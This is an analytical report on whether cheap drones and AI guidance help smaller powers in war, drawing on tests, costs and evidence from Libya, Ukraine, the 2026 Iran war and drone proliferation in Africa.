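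Price matters too, particularly for smaller powers. Adding a $1,000 computer to the $800 drone with a guidance module would raise its cost to $1,800. Even if every drone then reached its target, each arrival would cost $1,800, compared with $1,070 before. To justify the expense, a general-purpose model would have to do something the cheap module can't, such as replace the pilot or search for targets that nobody has seen yet.

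GovAI expects militaries to combine approaches, probably running the most sophisticated models on computers away from the drone or on small numbers of large, expensive drones, and simpler ones on mass-produced drones. At least at first, this would favour states that can afford large drones and protect their radio links.

### Models that write drone software

A language model too large to run on a drone can still write the drone's software beforehand, much as the models in Baek's test wrote inventory programs.

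Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested drone autonomy with a civilian task: finding a particular person in an office and following them. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, divided the task into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, spotting the person, and following them. Its staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, first wrote their own solutions with AI coding tools. They then tested whether 15 models could match those solutions in simulation.

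The best of the 15, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's solutions on four of the five parts in at least one of ten attempts, and on three parts on average. Mapping was its weak point, and the frontier model score for mapping was about 47% of the standard. On a real drone, its software followed a person better than the staff's did. But errors in the map carried over into navigation, and the software mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it.

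Bloj (2026) reports in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass the benchmark. The test is far from combat conditions, since the drones flew slowly around a single office with only a few people in it. But it shows that a model can now do work that once took a small team with several kinds of expertise.

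For smaller powers, using language models to write drone software may matter sooner than running the models on the drone. Ordinary software can run on a cheap chip and needs no link to an AI company. However, GovAI reports that safeguards on American companies' models make it hard for drone developers to use them to write code for military autonomy. The developers also can't retrain those models on military data, because the weights are private.

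### What smaller powers can obtain

The chips are easy to get. Nvidia's Jetsons are general-purpose computers for robots and other machines, and drone makers in China and Russia use them. DroneXL reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons: the V2U, a version of the Shahed, the Molniya attack drone and a cruise missile. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that it is available through resale markets. Most smaller powers can simply order one. GovAI does not think American leverage over these chips is guaranteed, because other manufacturers claim theirs are more efficient, more powerful or cheaper.

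The Molniya is cheap and Russia builds it in large numbers, so onboard AI is no longer limited to expensive missiles. The module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so the investigators could read its navigation images and targeting code. When a military sends such software into enemy territory, the enemy may be able to recover and reuse it.

Open-weight models are also easy to obtain, and GovAI finds that the best ones are Chinese. The US military would have to choose between Chinese models and possibly inferior American ones. Smaller powers may worry less about where a model comes from, although a hidden flaw could hurt them just as badly.

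Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* argues that these advantages won't last, because a drone run by a language model depends on the information it receives, and the United States and China have far more satellites, aircraft and intelligence to supply it. In 2024 the American Maven system had 179 live data feeds. The argument is plausible for finding a hidden missile launcher deep inside a country, but weaker for attacking lorries on a known supply road, where the drone's own camera may be enough. It also depends on a link good enough to send the drone this information, and a human pilot or a model in a data centre could often use the same link.

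Combat data are harder to obtain than chips or models. Steckler compares military drones with the self-driving cars of the American company Waymo. Waymo has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, yet the cars still need remote staff to help them in difficult situations. No military has comparable data for a battlefield it has not yet fought on, and money alone doesn't solve the problem. A US Army project manager said in 2024 that the army's data were scattered and unlabelled, and the navy keeps only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. A country at war, such as Ukraine, can collect footage of real targets, decoys and jamming every day, but a smaller power at peace has to buy such data, persuade an ally to share them or rely on simulations.

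Testing is more affordable. By the rule that applied to simulated airstrikes, 59 flights without an attack on a wrong object would give 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than 5%. Even if every flight destroyed an $800 drone, the drones would cost only about $47,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 1% would take 299 such flights and about $239,000 worth of drones. But the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test, so snow, smoke or a new type of decoy would each require another round of flights. Building a realistic test range and finding people to play a clever enemy would probably cost more than the drones.

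Skilled pilots are also still needed. GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of them for the foreseeable future, because AI models still fail in unpredictable conditions. Steckler judges that most FPV drones are only as effective as the person flying them, even though many now include some AI. A smaller power that bought guidance modules instead of training pilots would have few people able to start the attacks that the modules can finish.

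## Evidence from wars fought with drones and AI

In war, drones are used against people who hide, shoot back and adapt, which no test range fully reproduces. But the effect of drones on the result is hard to isolate, because other weapons, allies, terrain and training also affect it.

### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues tested the popular claims that drones favour the attacker, strengthen the weaker side and make close combat unnecessary. They examined three recent wars and rejected all three claims.

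Their argument starts from the danger of flying. Since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have forced air forces and air defences to compete at hiding from and finding each other. An aircraft stands out against the sky, while a missile launcher can hide among hills and buildings, move, or switch off its radar. A drone is as exposed as any other aircraft, so to get past good defences it needs help from jammers, decoys, intelligence and skilled crews. The stronger side usually has more of all of these.

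Libya is their best case, because the same drones failed and then succeeded. In 2019 the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, backed by Turkey, was fighting the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, who was backed by the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Egypt. Turkey gave the government 12 of its TB2 drones between May and July, and Haftar's Russian-made air defences destroyed nearly all of them within a few months. In November Turkey sent anti-aircraft missiles, which shot down Haftar's drones, and a powerful jamming system, which jammed his radars. The government could then resume its own strikes. In May 2020 Haftar's air-defence crews learned to switch off their radars and aim with cameras instead, and they shot down several more Turkish drones, but too late to change the outcome.

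In early 2020, Turkish forces attacking near Idlib, Syria, located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian air defences and then struck with drones and artillery. When the Syrians stopped using phones and passed messages on paper, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage.

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 seems to be much stronger evidence that drones are effective. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 light aircraft to remote control and flew them as bait. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them, which gave away their positions, and in the first phase of the war Azerbaijan destroyed about 60 air defence systems. But Azerbaijan was spending more than three times as much on defence as Armenia ($2.2 billion against $638 million) and had extensive Turkish help. Most of Armenia's air defences dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Fog also kept the drones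 out of the most important battle, for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach it, then fought some 2,000 defenders at close range.

These cases show that drones were not enough by themselves, but they are weaker evidence on whether drones narrow the gap between strong and weak. Calcara and colleagues count the stronger side's greater use of drones as evidence against such narrowing, but a weaker side could use fewer drones and still gain more from each. Libya is also ambiguous, since the government began the campaign as the weaker side and ended it by breaking the siege of Tripoli. The study relies on news reports and open-source assessments, and Calcara and colleagues call their evidence "not definitive". It offers almost no evidence about AI, because people flew the large drones remotely.

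### Whether the argument applies to cheap drones

The study covers only drones weighing more than 600 kg at take-off. Horowitz and Kahn note that such drones can cost millions of dollars each, so their owners can't treat them as disposable.

High loss rates matter less when drones are cheap. Between early 2019 and mid-2020 the Libyan government lost 22 of its 24 drones, or 92%, and for part of that time it could not carry out strikes. On 13–14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine, and the Ukrainian air force reported stopping 1,473 of them, or 94% (The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*). Russia's loss rate was slightly higher than Libya's, but the other 94 drones may have got through, and Russia could afford to launch more.

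Cheap drones also need less support, at least at short range. An FPV pilot a few kilometres from the target needs no airfield or satellites. Longer flights still need more support, and destroying enemy defences makes them easier. An investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience told The Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian attacks on Russian air defence and electronic warfare equipment rose by 300% in March and April 2026, with nearly 80 systems targeted. Azerbaijan did much the same to Armenia, a weaker opponent than Russia.

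Troops can also still hide from drones. On 13 November 2026 Russian forces attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, and Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 Russian troops, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). Ukrainian units likewise resupply at night, in bad weather and under trees.

So the competition between hiding and finding has continued since cheap drones arrived. But there is now less reason to think it favours the stronger side, because that conclusion depended largely on drones being too expensive to lose.

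### Ukraine's drones and the casualty figures

Ukraine produced an estimated four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and was on track for five to six million in 2026, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. In June 2026 a deputy defence minister said the country could make up to 20 million a year if its allies paid. Russian strikes have not seriously reduced production, partly because Ukraine spreads it across many small workshops.

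Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75–85% of casualties in the front-line zone to drones. The Spectator Australia's *The drone delusion* (2026) gives a higher estimate for Russian casualties in March 2026, attributing 33,600 of 35,000 (96%) to drones. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) puts Russian casualties from drones at 302,000 from the start of the year to late October.

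ArmyInform is the Ukrainian military's news agency, and Ukraine has reasons to publish high figures, since it is asking allies to pay for drones and hoping to discourage Russian recruits. The method of counting probably favours drones as well, because a drone's camera often records the hit, whereas nobody films most of the shells that land in a trench. But Russian military bloggers provide some support, estimating that soldiers survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes once they reach certain parts of the front (CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*). Drones are clearly killing a great many people, even if the exact share is doubtful.

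A high share of casualties from drones does not show that drones have made the war deadlier. If artillery causes 80 of every 100 casualties one year and drones cause 80 of every 100 the next, drones may simply have replaced artillery. The share also doesn't show what AI contributed, because most of these drones have human pilots.

AI matters more in attacks further behind the front, where jamming and distance make it hard for operators to stay connected to their drones. The Hornet drone, built by a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, costs around $5,000, flies up to 200 km and can attack partly on its own. In May 2026 a Ukrainian unit published footage of Hornets hunting supply lorries around Mariupol, up to 160 km behind the front. The Ukrainian drone operator Dmytro Putiata told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had moved its depots and command posts from 60–80 km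 behind the front to 100–120 km, and in some cases further.

Moving depots back reduces how much an army's lorries can deliver. If a lorry that used to drive 70 km each way now drives 110 km, it spends 57% longer on the road for each load. Ignoring loading time, the same fleet delivers about 36% less. Ukraine can therefore reduce Russian supplies without hitting any lorries, as long as Russia believes that the nearer depots are unsafe.

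Both armies also use software to connect drones, intelligence and commanders. Kasapoğlu, of the Hudson Institute, describes these networks as fighting "at machine speed". Steckler reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes. Neither Kasapoğlu nor Syrskyi says how many more targets the networks allow an army to hit.

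### Russia's adaptation and the front line

Russia has adapted quickly, though not always well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compared the two sides and found that the Russian state centrally directs the development and production of new weapons, and that each side is ahead in some areas. Rob Lee, an American expert on the Russian military, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had closed the gap in drones for a while in 2025, which partly explains its advances that year.

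Russia then suffered several setbacks at once, none of them a failure of AI. Ukraine caused only one of them, in February 2026, when it got Russian forces largely cut off from Starlink, an American satellite internet service that is cheap, fast and very hard to jam. Putiata says that over four months Russia's new drone force recruited only 16% of the students it wanted. Russia's best drone unit, Rubicon, expanded by lowering its entry standards, and centralisation took drones away from ordinary brigades. Russia had also invested heavily in drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, but the price of a 50 km spool has risen from $300 to around $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

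The front line has moved very little. In February 2026 Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 km²) in five days, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute largely to its expanded drone operations. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front, assessed that Russia lost more territory than it gained in both September and October (Cole (2026), in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*).

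Sources disagree on whether Russia gained or lost territory overall in November. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites ISW's estimate of a small net Russian gain, while *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports a net Russian loss.

| Month in 2026 | Russians killed or seriously wounded, by Ukraine's count | Net change in Russian-held territory |
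|---|---|---|
| April | 35,203 | Gain of 141 km², by the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState |
| October | 54,400 | Loss, by ISW |
| November | 68,104 | Gain of just under 20 km², by ISW, or loss of 88 km², by Костенко's report |

Dividing Russia's November casualties by ISW's figure for its net territorial gain gives about 3,400 casualties per square kilometre, compared with 250 in April. That exaggerates the change, because Russia seized or consolidated nearly 197 km² in November but lost almost as much elsewhere. Dividing by 197 km² instead gives about 350. The rising casualties may also reflect more attacks rather than deadlier drones, since Russia has often intensified its operations before peace talks, as it did before those in Abu Dhabi in November (Rushton, 2026, in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging*).

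Russia has still gained territory over the whole year. Ukraine's army chief puts Russia's gains in 2026 at about 1,700 km², or roughly 0.3% of the country, while Russia claims 6,500 km² (Vivdych (2026), in *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026, not the 6,500*). In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, the pseudonymous analyst Jomini of the West (2026) judges that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run its course. Meanwhile, Russia is bombarding cities more heavily, with three daytime strikes in a row in early December (Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*).

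A smaller army has therefore held a larger one almost to a standstill, and Ukraine's position has improved since 2025. It is harder to judge whether drones have made the exchange of losses more favourable to Ukraine, because Lanchester's law concerns the ratio between the two sides' losses, and these are one side's figures for the other's losses.

### The dispute over a drone revolution

Early in the war in Ukraine, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that new technology was changing warfare only gradually. Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) sets out his evidence. By then Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of the tanks they started with. Tank losses had also been heavy in earlier wars, but nobody had concluded from them that the tank was obsolete, as many people did from the losses in Ukraine. Britain lost 98% of its tanks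 in four days at Amiens in 1918. Germany's losses, including replacement tanks, equalled 113% of its initial tank force in 1943 and 122% in 1944.

Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. Assuming that it caused 85% of Russian casualties, he calculated that Ukraine inflicted about eight casualties for every hundred shells, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as slow, steady growth, and explained that armies adapt by jamming guided weapons, spreading out, digging in and hiding, so a weapon achieves much less in war than it could in theory.

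If drones now cause around 80% of casualties, his assumption about artillery no longer holds, but his method can still give a rough figure for drones. At a rate of five to six million a year, Ukraine would have built about 4.2 to 5 million drones in the first ten months of 2026. It reports 302,000 casualties for that period, or six to seven for every hundred drones built, which is close to his figure for shells. This understates the effect of attack drones, because the total includes drones that carry supplies, watch the enemy or shoot down other drones, and some were still in storage. Even so, it suggests that drones' effect comes largely from their numbers, and that most still fail to hit anyone.

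Later sceptics focus on results rather than casualties. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the retired Canadian officers Charles Oliviero and Phil Halton compare drones to the machine gun, which also stopped armies from moving until they learned to combine infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft. Drones can deny ground to the enemy but can't occupy it, and they have had limited strategic effect for either side. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) suggest that drones may look dominant partly because armies are manoeuvring badly.

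A 2025 exercise in Estonia provides some evidence for this explanation. About ten Ukrainian drone operators reportedly "destroyed" nearly 20 armoured vehicles of a NATO force in a day. Oliviero and Halton reply that the NATO troops had not learned to disperse and hide from drones as the Ukrainians had. If so, well-trained armies could regain much of what they have lost to drones, but they would first have to retrain to counter a threat that took only about ten people to mount.

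*High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2026) cites reports that FPV drones accounted for only 10–15% of destroyed vehicles, and that most of these drones hit vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped. Mandle also argues that Russia's larger army could outlast Ukraine's, and reports predictions that both sides would have to discuss peace in 2025, with Russia probably keeping the land it had taken. His examples end in December 2024, and the war has since gone differently. Ukraine is still fighting, and Russia's advance nearly stopped in 2026.

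Replies to the sceptics vary in strength. Davis thinks the debate over whether drones favour attack or defence misses the larger change, which is that precise weapons have become cheap and plentiful. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses the middle position of the American defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He believes drones have "revolutionized the close fight" in Ukraine because the front has barely moved for years, not because drones will always beat armies that combine tanks, infantry and artillery.

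Even the sceptics observe that drones deny ground, and this matters more for smaller powers than whether drones count as a "revolution". A conqueror has to take and hold territory, so a country resisting conquest can succeed by preventing that. For Ukraine, a stalemate may mean national survival, though it counts as limited strategic effect for Russia. This is a reason to expect cheap drones to help smaller powers more in defence than in attack.

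### The 2026 war with Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Iran used precise mass against a far richer opponent that also had some. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in the war's second week, describe Iran's plan as outlasting its enemies' supply of interceptors. Iran fired thousands of one-way attack drones and also ballistic missiles at Israel, American bases and countries across the region. By 2 March, the United Arab Emirates alone had reported facing 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles.

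Defenders shot down most of the drones, but those that got through did serious harm. One attack killed six American service members, and others destroyed radars. The Kyiv Independent estimates that Shaheds did more than $1 billion in damage to American facilities in the Gulf. The drones also used up scarce ammunition. Ukraine's president said that defenders in the Middle East had fired more Patriot missiles in three days than Ukraine had fired since 2022. The United States asked Ukraine for help with drone defence, and more than 200 Ukrainian drone pilots were in the Gulf by the end of March.

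American and Israeli aircraft struck Iranian infrastructure day after day and steadily destroyed Iran's ballistic missile launchers, so Iran fired fewer missiles and had to rely more on drones. Cheap drones gave Iran some ability to hurt much stronger attackers, but they did not protect it from being bombed or give it military parity.

### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

Suppose a country launches 1,000 one-way attack drones that cost $50,000 each, for a total of $50 million. The defender's cost depends almost entirely on what it fires at them. The table assumes that every interceptor hits.

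| Interceptor | Price each | Cost of stopping 1,000 drones | Compared with the attacker's $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Patriot | $4 million | $4 billion | 80 times as much |
| Coyote, an American anti-drone missile | $125,000 | $125 million | 2.5 times as much |
| Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,300 | $2.3 million | About a twentieth |

If half of the interceptors miss, destroying each drone takes two on average and costs twice as much. Two Stings would still cost far less than the drone they destroy. Ukrainian officials credit interceptor drones with about 30% of the attack drones shot down on 13–14 May 2026, and Stings alone with over 300. Cheap interceptors could therefore weaken the advantage of precise mass, although these prices exclude radars and pilots.

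Cost ratios don't decide wars by themselves, partly because they leave out the value of what the interceptor protects. If a $50,000 drone would otherwise destroy a $100 million radar, a $4 million missile that works nine times out of ten prevents $90 million in losses on average. Firing the same missile at a drone heading for an empty warehouse wouldn't be worth the cost, but defenders often don't know where a drone is going, so they may have to fire anyway.

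The two sides may also have very different budgets. A bill of $4 billion is about 0.4% of American defence appropriations for 2026, a budget that a smaller power under attack could not match. For the United States, the shortage of missiles was more pressing than the cost. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, so replacing 1,000 would take 20 months at that rate, however much the government was willing to pay.

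Defenders can also destroy drones before launch. If air strikes destroy half of the 1,000 drones, the defender needs 500 fewer Patriots and saves $2 billion, less the cost of the strikes. That is why Horowitz and Kahn consider Iran's launch sites such an important target. The United States could reach those sites, but a small state attacked by a large one often can't reach its attacker's, so the same exchange of drones and missiles may ruin one defender but not another.

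The attacker has to achieve something with the drones that get through. If defenders stop 80% of them, 200 arrive, at an average cost of $250,000 each. That could be a cheap way to hit oil depots or radars. But if the attacker wants to make a government surrender, 200 hits may achieve nothing, or may make the country's people more determined to fight on.

### Maven and the school at Minab

In the same war, AI helped the stronger side. American forces, with the help of Maven, struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Steckler credits AI with significantly increasing the speed and scale of the strikes.

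It is unclear how much of the increase came from the newest models. Even before Claude was added, Maven could process an estimated 1,000 targets a day, about three times as many as were struck on an average day. If that estimate is right, strikes were limited for most of the war by something other than target processing, such as the supply of aircraft, bombs or approvals. Claude may still have helped by freeing staff or letting commanders choose among more targets.

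Faster targeting also produces more mistakes. If 99% of 13,000 target selections were correct, 130 would still be wrong. Staff who approve hundreds of targets a day have less time to check each one.

The most notorious strike of the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played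 (The Next Web, June 2026).

More than one of these explanations could be true. If the records behind the strike were out of date, a careful officer working without AI might have made the same mistake. Software could still have contributed by presenting an old record as a current target, or by moving it through the process before anyone checked it. Finding out what happened would require the system's logs and the records of who approved the strike.

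The speed did not bring strategic success. Steckler compares the number of targets with the hundreds of thousands of sorties over Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of progress, and judges that AI has not changed how America fights. AI helped the United States do more of what it could already do. This still matters to a smaller power under attack, because an opponent that can strike hundreds of targets a day can do enormous damage even if it does not achieve its political aims.

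### Separating AI from everything else

Ukraine's improvement in 2026 has several possible causes, and many of them coincided, so the timing does little to show which mattered most. Russia lost access to Starlink in February, the same month Ukraine retook 78 square miles. Over the following months, Ukraine increased its strikes behind the front and learned to counter Russian infiltration, while Russia ran short of drone pilots. Better AI guidance was spreading over the same period.

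The effect of AI is hardest to separate from the effect of cheap drones. Suppose an army doubles its drones from 10,000 a month to 20,000, and AI guidance doubles the share that hit from 20% to 40%. Monthly hits rise from 2,000 to 8,000. More drones alone would have added 2,000 hits, and so would better guidance alone. The other 2,000 occur only because the army did both, so there is no correct way to credit them to either. Fibre-optic drones complicate this further, since guidance software may add little where enough cable is available.

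Foreign help also affects how well AI works. Responsible Statecraft calls Ukraine's access to American satellite surveillance and Starlink a decisive advantage. A targeting program will perform better with good satellite pictures than without them, and an observer who sees only the hits might credit the software. AEI's *The Future of War* reports that Russia, too, has turned to a foreign supplier, North Korea, for most of its artillery munitions and ballistic missiles. In Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, Turkey supplied jammers and expertise as well as drones.

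Geography favoured drones in most of these wars. Idlib is minutes by air from the Turkish border, and no part of Nagorno-Karabakh was more than 70 km from Azerbaijani territory. The front in Ukraine is about 600 miles long and has moved slowly for years, so there is time for pilots to learn the terrain and for software to be trained on it. Results from these wars may not apply at sea, in jungle or on a fast-moving front.

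More wars of this kind would not solve the problem, because armies give their best equipment to their best units and send those units where the fighting matters most. A unit with AI-guided drones might do better because of its pilots, or worse because of the sector it has to hold. Ukraine could get a much clearer answer by distributing guidance modules at random when it has too few for every crew. It could choose by lottery which of several similar crews receive them first, then compare hits per drone and per pilot after a month. That would measure what the software adds to a crew's performance, but not how the balance between the two sides changes once Russia has the same software.

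## Records of how drones, software and know-how reach smaller powers

Most of the armies and armed groups now fighting with drones got at least some of their drones, parts or training from abroad. Researchers have tracked this trade through statistics, cargo flights, attack counts and wreckage. These records show fairly well how drones have spread, but they contain very little about the spread of AI.

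### Which states acquire drones

In 2017 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz published *Droning On*, a statistical study of drone proliferation. They found that states facing terrorism or a territorial dispute were more likely to seek drones, and that states with more technical capacity were more likely to obtain the most advanced ones. The second finding is a poor guide to the present because a state with no aircraft industry can now buy armed drones ready-made, and an armed group can assemble small ones from parts that anyone can order.

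The main public database of arms transfers, run by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers unmanned aircraft only if they weigh at least 20 kg. It therefore includes sales of Turkish TB2s but not shipments of FPV drones. Researchers who study small drones have to count attacks or trace individual shipments instead.

### The suppliers

In a policy brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute (2026), Delina Goxho describes "drone diplomacy", in which governments sell drones quickly and with few conditions to gain influence, market share or raw materials. Turkey and its best-known drone company, Baykar, attach no human rights conditions to military sales in Africa. A senior Malian officer said, "with Turkey, we have a speed we don't have elsewhere". China has traded its Wing Loong drones for natural resources, and Iran, which is under sanctions, sells drones for income and regional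 influence. In the records, the United Arab Emirates mostly passes on drones made elsewhere. Three of these four suppliers are smaller powers, so much of the trade needs no approval from Washington or Beijing.

Ethiopia shows how quickly drones can reach a smaller power. In late 2021 rebel forces from the Tigray region were advancing on the capital. Open-source trackers counted 51 suspicious cargo flights into the country in September and October, 45 from the UAE and six from Iran. By the end of the year, Turkish defence exports to Ethiopia had reached $60 million, up from almost nothing the year before. The flight data don't show what the aircraft carried, and the export figure covers all defence goods, but Ethiopia did acquire Turkish, Iranian and Chinese drones during the war. It would not have needed many. If a large drone and its ground equipment cost $5 million, $60 million would buy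 12.

In Small Wars Journal's *Sabotage from Afar* (2026), Zaid Al-Ali, who has supported peace negotiations in the region, writes that these drones fundamentally altered the battlefield when the Ethiopian army was close to collapse. They probably helped a great deal, although the rebels were by then far from home, which would have strained their supplies. The government's gains were also against an insurgency, so they are little evidence of whether drones would help it against a stronger state.

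Both sides in Sudan's war have found foreign drone suppliers. The army has received Iranian Mohajer-6 drones on cargo flights to Port Sudan and Turkish TB2s through Egypt. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which has fought the army since April 2023, has no air force. The Egmont Institute names the UAE as the RSF's main backer and says it provides Chinese-made one-way attack drones and Serbian-made quadcopters that drop mortar bombs, allegedly through Chad and Libya. The UAE denies arming the RSF. Al-Ali argues that drones kept the RSF in the war after the army had driven it out of Khartoum. If so, drones helped the weaker side survive, and the army's drones then helped prolong the fighting.

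Al-Ali also argues that suppliers often fly the drones themselves or hire contractors to do it. He cites Turkey in Pakistan, contractors for the UAE in Sudan, and an undeclared Turkish force that supports the Sudanese army from an airbase in Egypt. These claims are hard to check because, as he points out, a captured drone reveals very little about who was operating it. If he is right, some recipients would lose the capability when the foreign crews left, even though a list of drone transfers would make them look like owners. His claim that many of these drones can fight fully autonomously and in swarms goes well beyond the evidence from tests and from Ukraine.

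### Counting strikes and deaths

Most of the casualty figures come from ACLED, a non-profit that monitors conflicts. Its researchers compile events from news reports, local partners and other published accounts. The table also includes a figure cited in allAfrica's *Sahel* from the research group Drone Wars UK. The other figures come from the Egmont Institute's brief.

| Place and period | Strikes | People harmed |
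|---|---|---|
| Thirteen African countries, 2024 | 484 | More than 1,170 casualties |
| African countries, November 2021 to November 2024 | Not given | About 943 civilians killed |
| Sudan, since April 2023 (ACLED) | Not given | At least 2,200 killed, 80% of them in 2025 |
| Amhara region of Ethiopia, since 2023 (ACLED) | More than 70 | At least 669 killed |
| Ethiopia, October 2023 to May 2024 | 53, in 35 incidents | 433 civilian casualties |

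In the first two rows, the Drone Wars UK figure covers only civilians who died, so its three-year total can be lower than the other row's count of casualties for one year. The totals also depend on the unit, and someone who counted incidents in Ethiopia instead of strikes would report 35 attacks rather than 53.

The strikes in Amhara killed nearly ten people each on average, while those across Africa in 2024 caused about 2.4 casualties each. Ethiopian strikes may really be deadlier, because they have repeatedly hit markets, clinics and schools. The Ethiopian military denies targeting civilians. Newspapers also probably missed strikes in remote parts of Amhara that killed nobody, which would raise the recorded average.

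A few attacks can account for a noticeable share of the recorded deaths. Three RSF strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in the Sudanese town of Kalogi killed more than 114 people, about a twentieth of all the drone deaths that ACLED had recorded in the war. Still, the figures imply about 1,760 drone deaths in Sudan in 2025 and 440 in the rest of the war. Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

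None of these counts records whether software helped to choose or hit the target. People could have flown all of these drones by remote control, and probably did fly most of them that way.

### Armed groups in the Sahel

The governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have TB2s. Their jihadist opponents mostly use cheap Chinese-made commercial drones, to which they attach grenades, small mortar shells or homemade bombs. The main groups are JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates mainly around Lake Chad.

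The United Nations' *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), which draws on what member states told the team, gives the best description of ISWAP's supply. ISWAP buys drone parts through open commercial channels and assembles them itself. It also expected a delivery of 25 drones from parties in Sudan in September 2025. Some of the trade is too small to appear in any arms-transfer database. For example, allAfrica's *Boko Haram* (2026) reports that Nigerian forces arrested a 64-year-old suspected supplier in a motor park with two drones, some accessories and 20 solar power banks.

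Drones remain a small part of what ISWAP does. It carried out more than 500 attacks between January and October 2025, and seven involved drones, up from one in all of 2024.

JNIM uses drones more, though it is hard to say how much more. Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*, a reposted BBC report from February 2026, cites ACLED's count of at least 69 strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023. A month later, The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) put JNIM's total at more than 100 cases of drone violence across the Sahel in three years. The second count covers a larger area and may define an event more broadly. Definitions can make a large difference. Of the 16 ISWAP drone incidents in The Guardian's figures, only ten were attacks, and the rest were surveillance or intelligence gathering.

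The quality of the attacks has also changed. *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes, 2025) reports that JNIM went from its first armed drone strike in September 2023 to more than a dozen coordinated operations by June 2025. *Ai-enabled purple teaming for counter-drone security in Sahel* (Milnes, 2026) reports FPV drones with anti-armour warheads, fibre-optic drones and a swarm of 25 drones among the region's armed groups. The "swarm" may have been 25 pilots flying their drones together rather than drones that coordinated themselves.

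### Trainers and footage

Countries can share know-how without supplying hardware. During the war with Iran, Ukrainians went to the Gulf to help Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE coordinate their defences against Iranian drones, and others worked with American troops to protect bases in Jordan. Ukraine, a smaller power, was passing expertise to the strongest military in the world as well as to other smaller powers.

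The Egmont Institute also reports, citing the newspaper The Arab Weekly, that Ukrainian specialists are training the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a rebel group in northern Mali, to use fibre-optic drones against Russian forces there. The UN monitoring team partly supports this account. It found that the FLA used more sophisticated drone techniques, but it does not mention who trained the group.

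Member states told the UN team that they feared these techniques would spread to JNIM and other groups. According to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the next UN report described a major JNIM offensive in Mali, coordinated with the FLA. The fear now looks more reasonable, because fighters who attack together can teach each other. It is unknown whether the FLA taught JNIM to fly fibre-optic drones.

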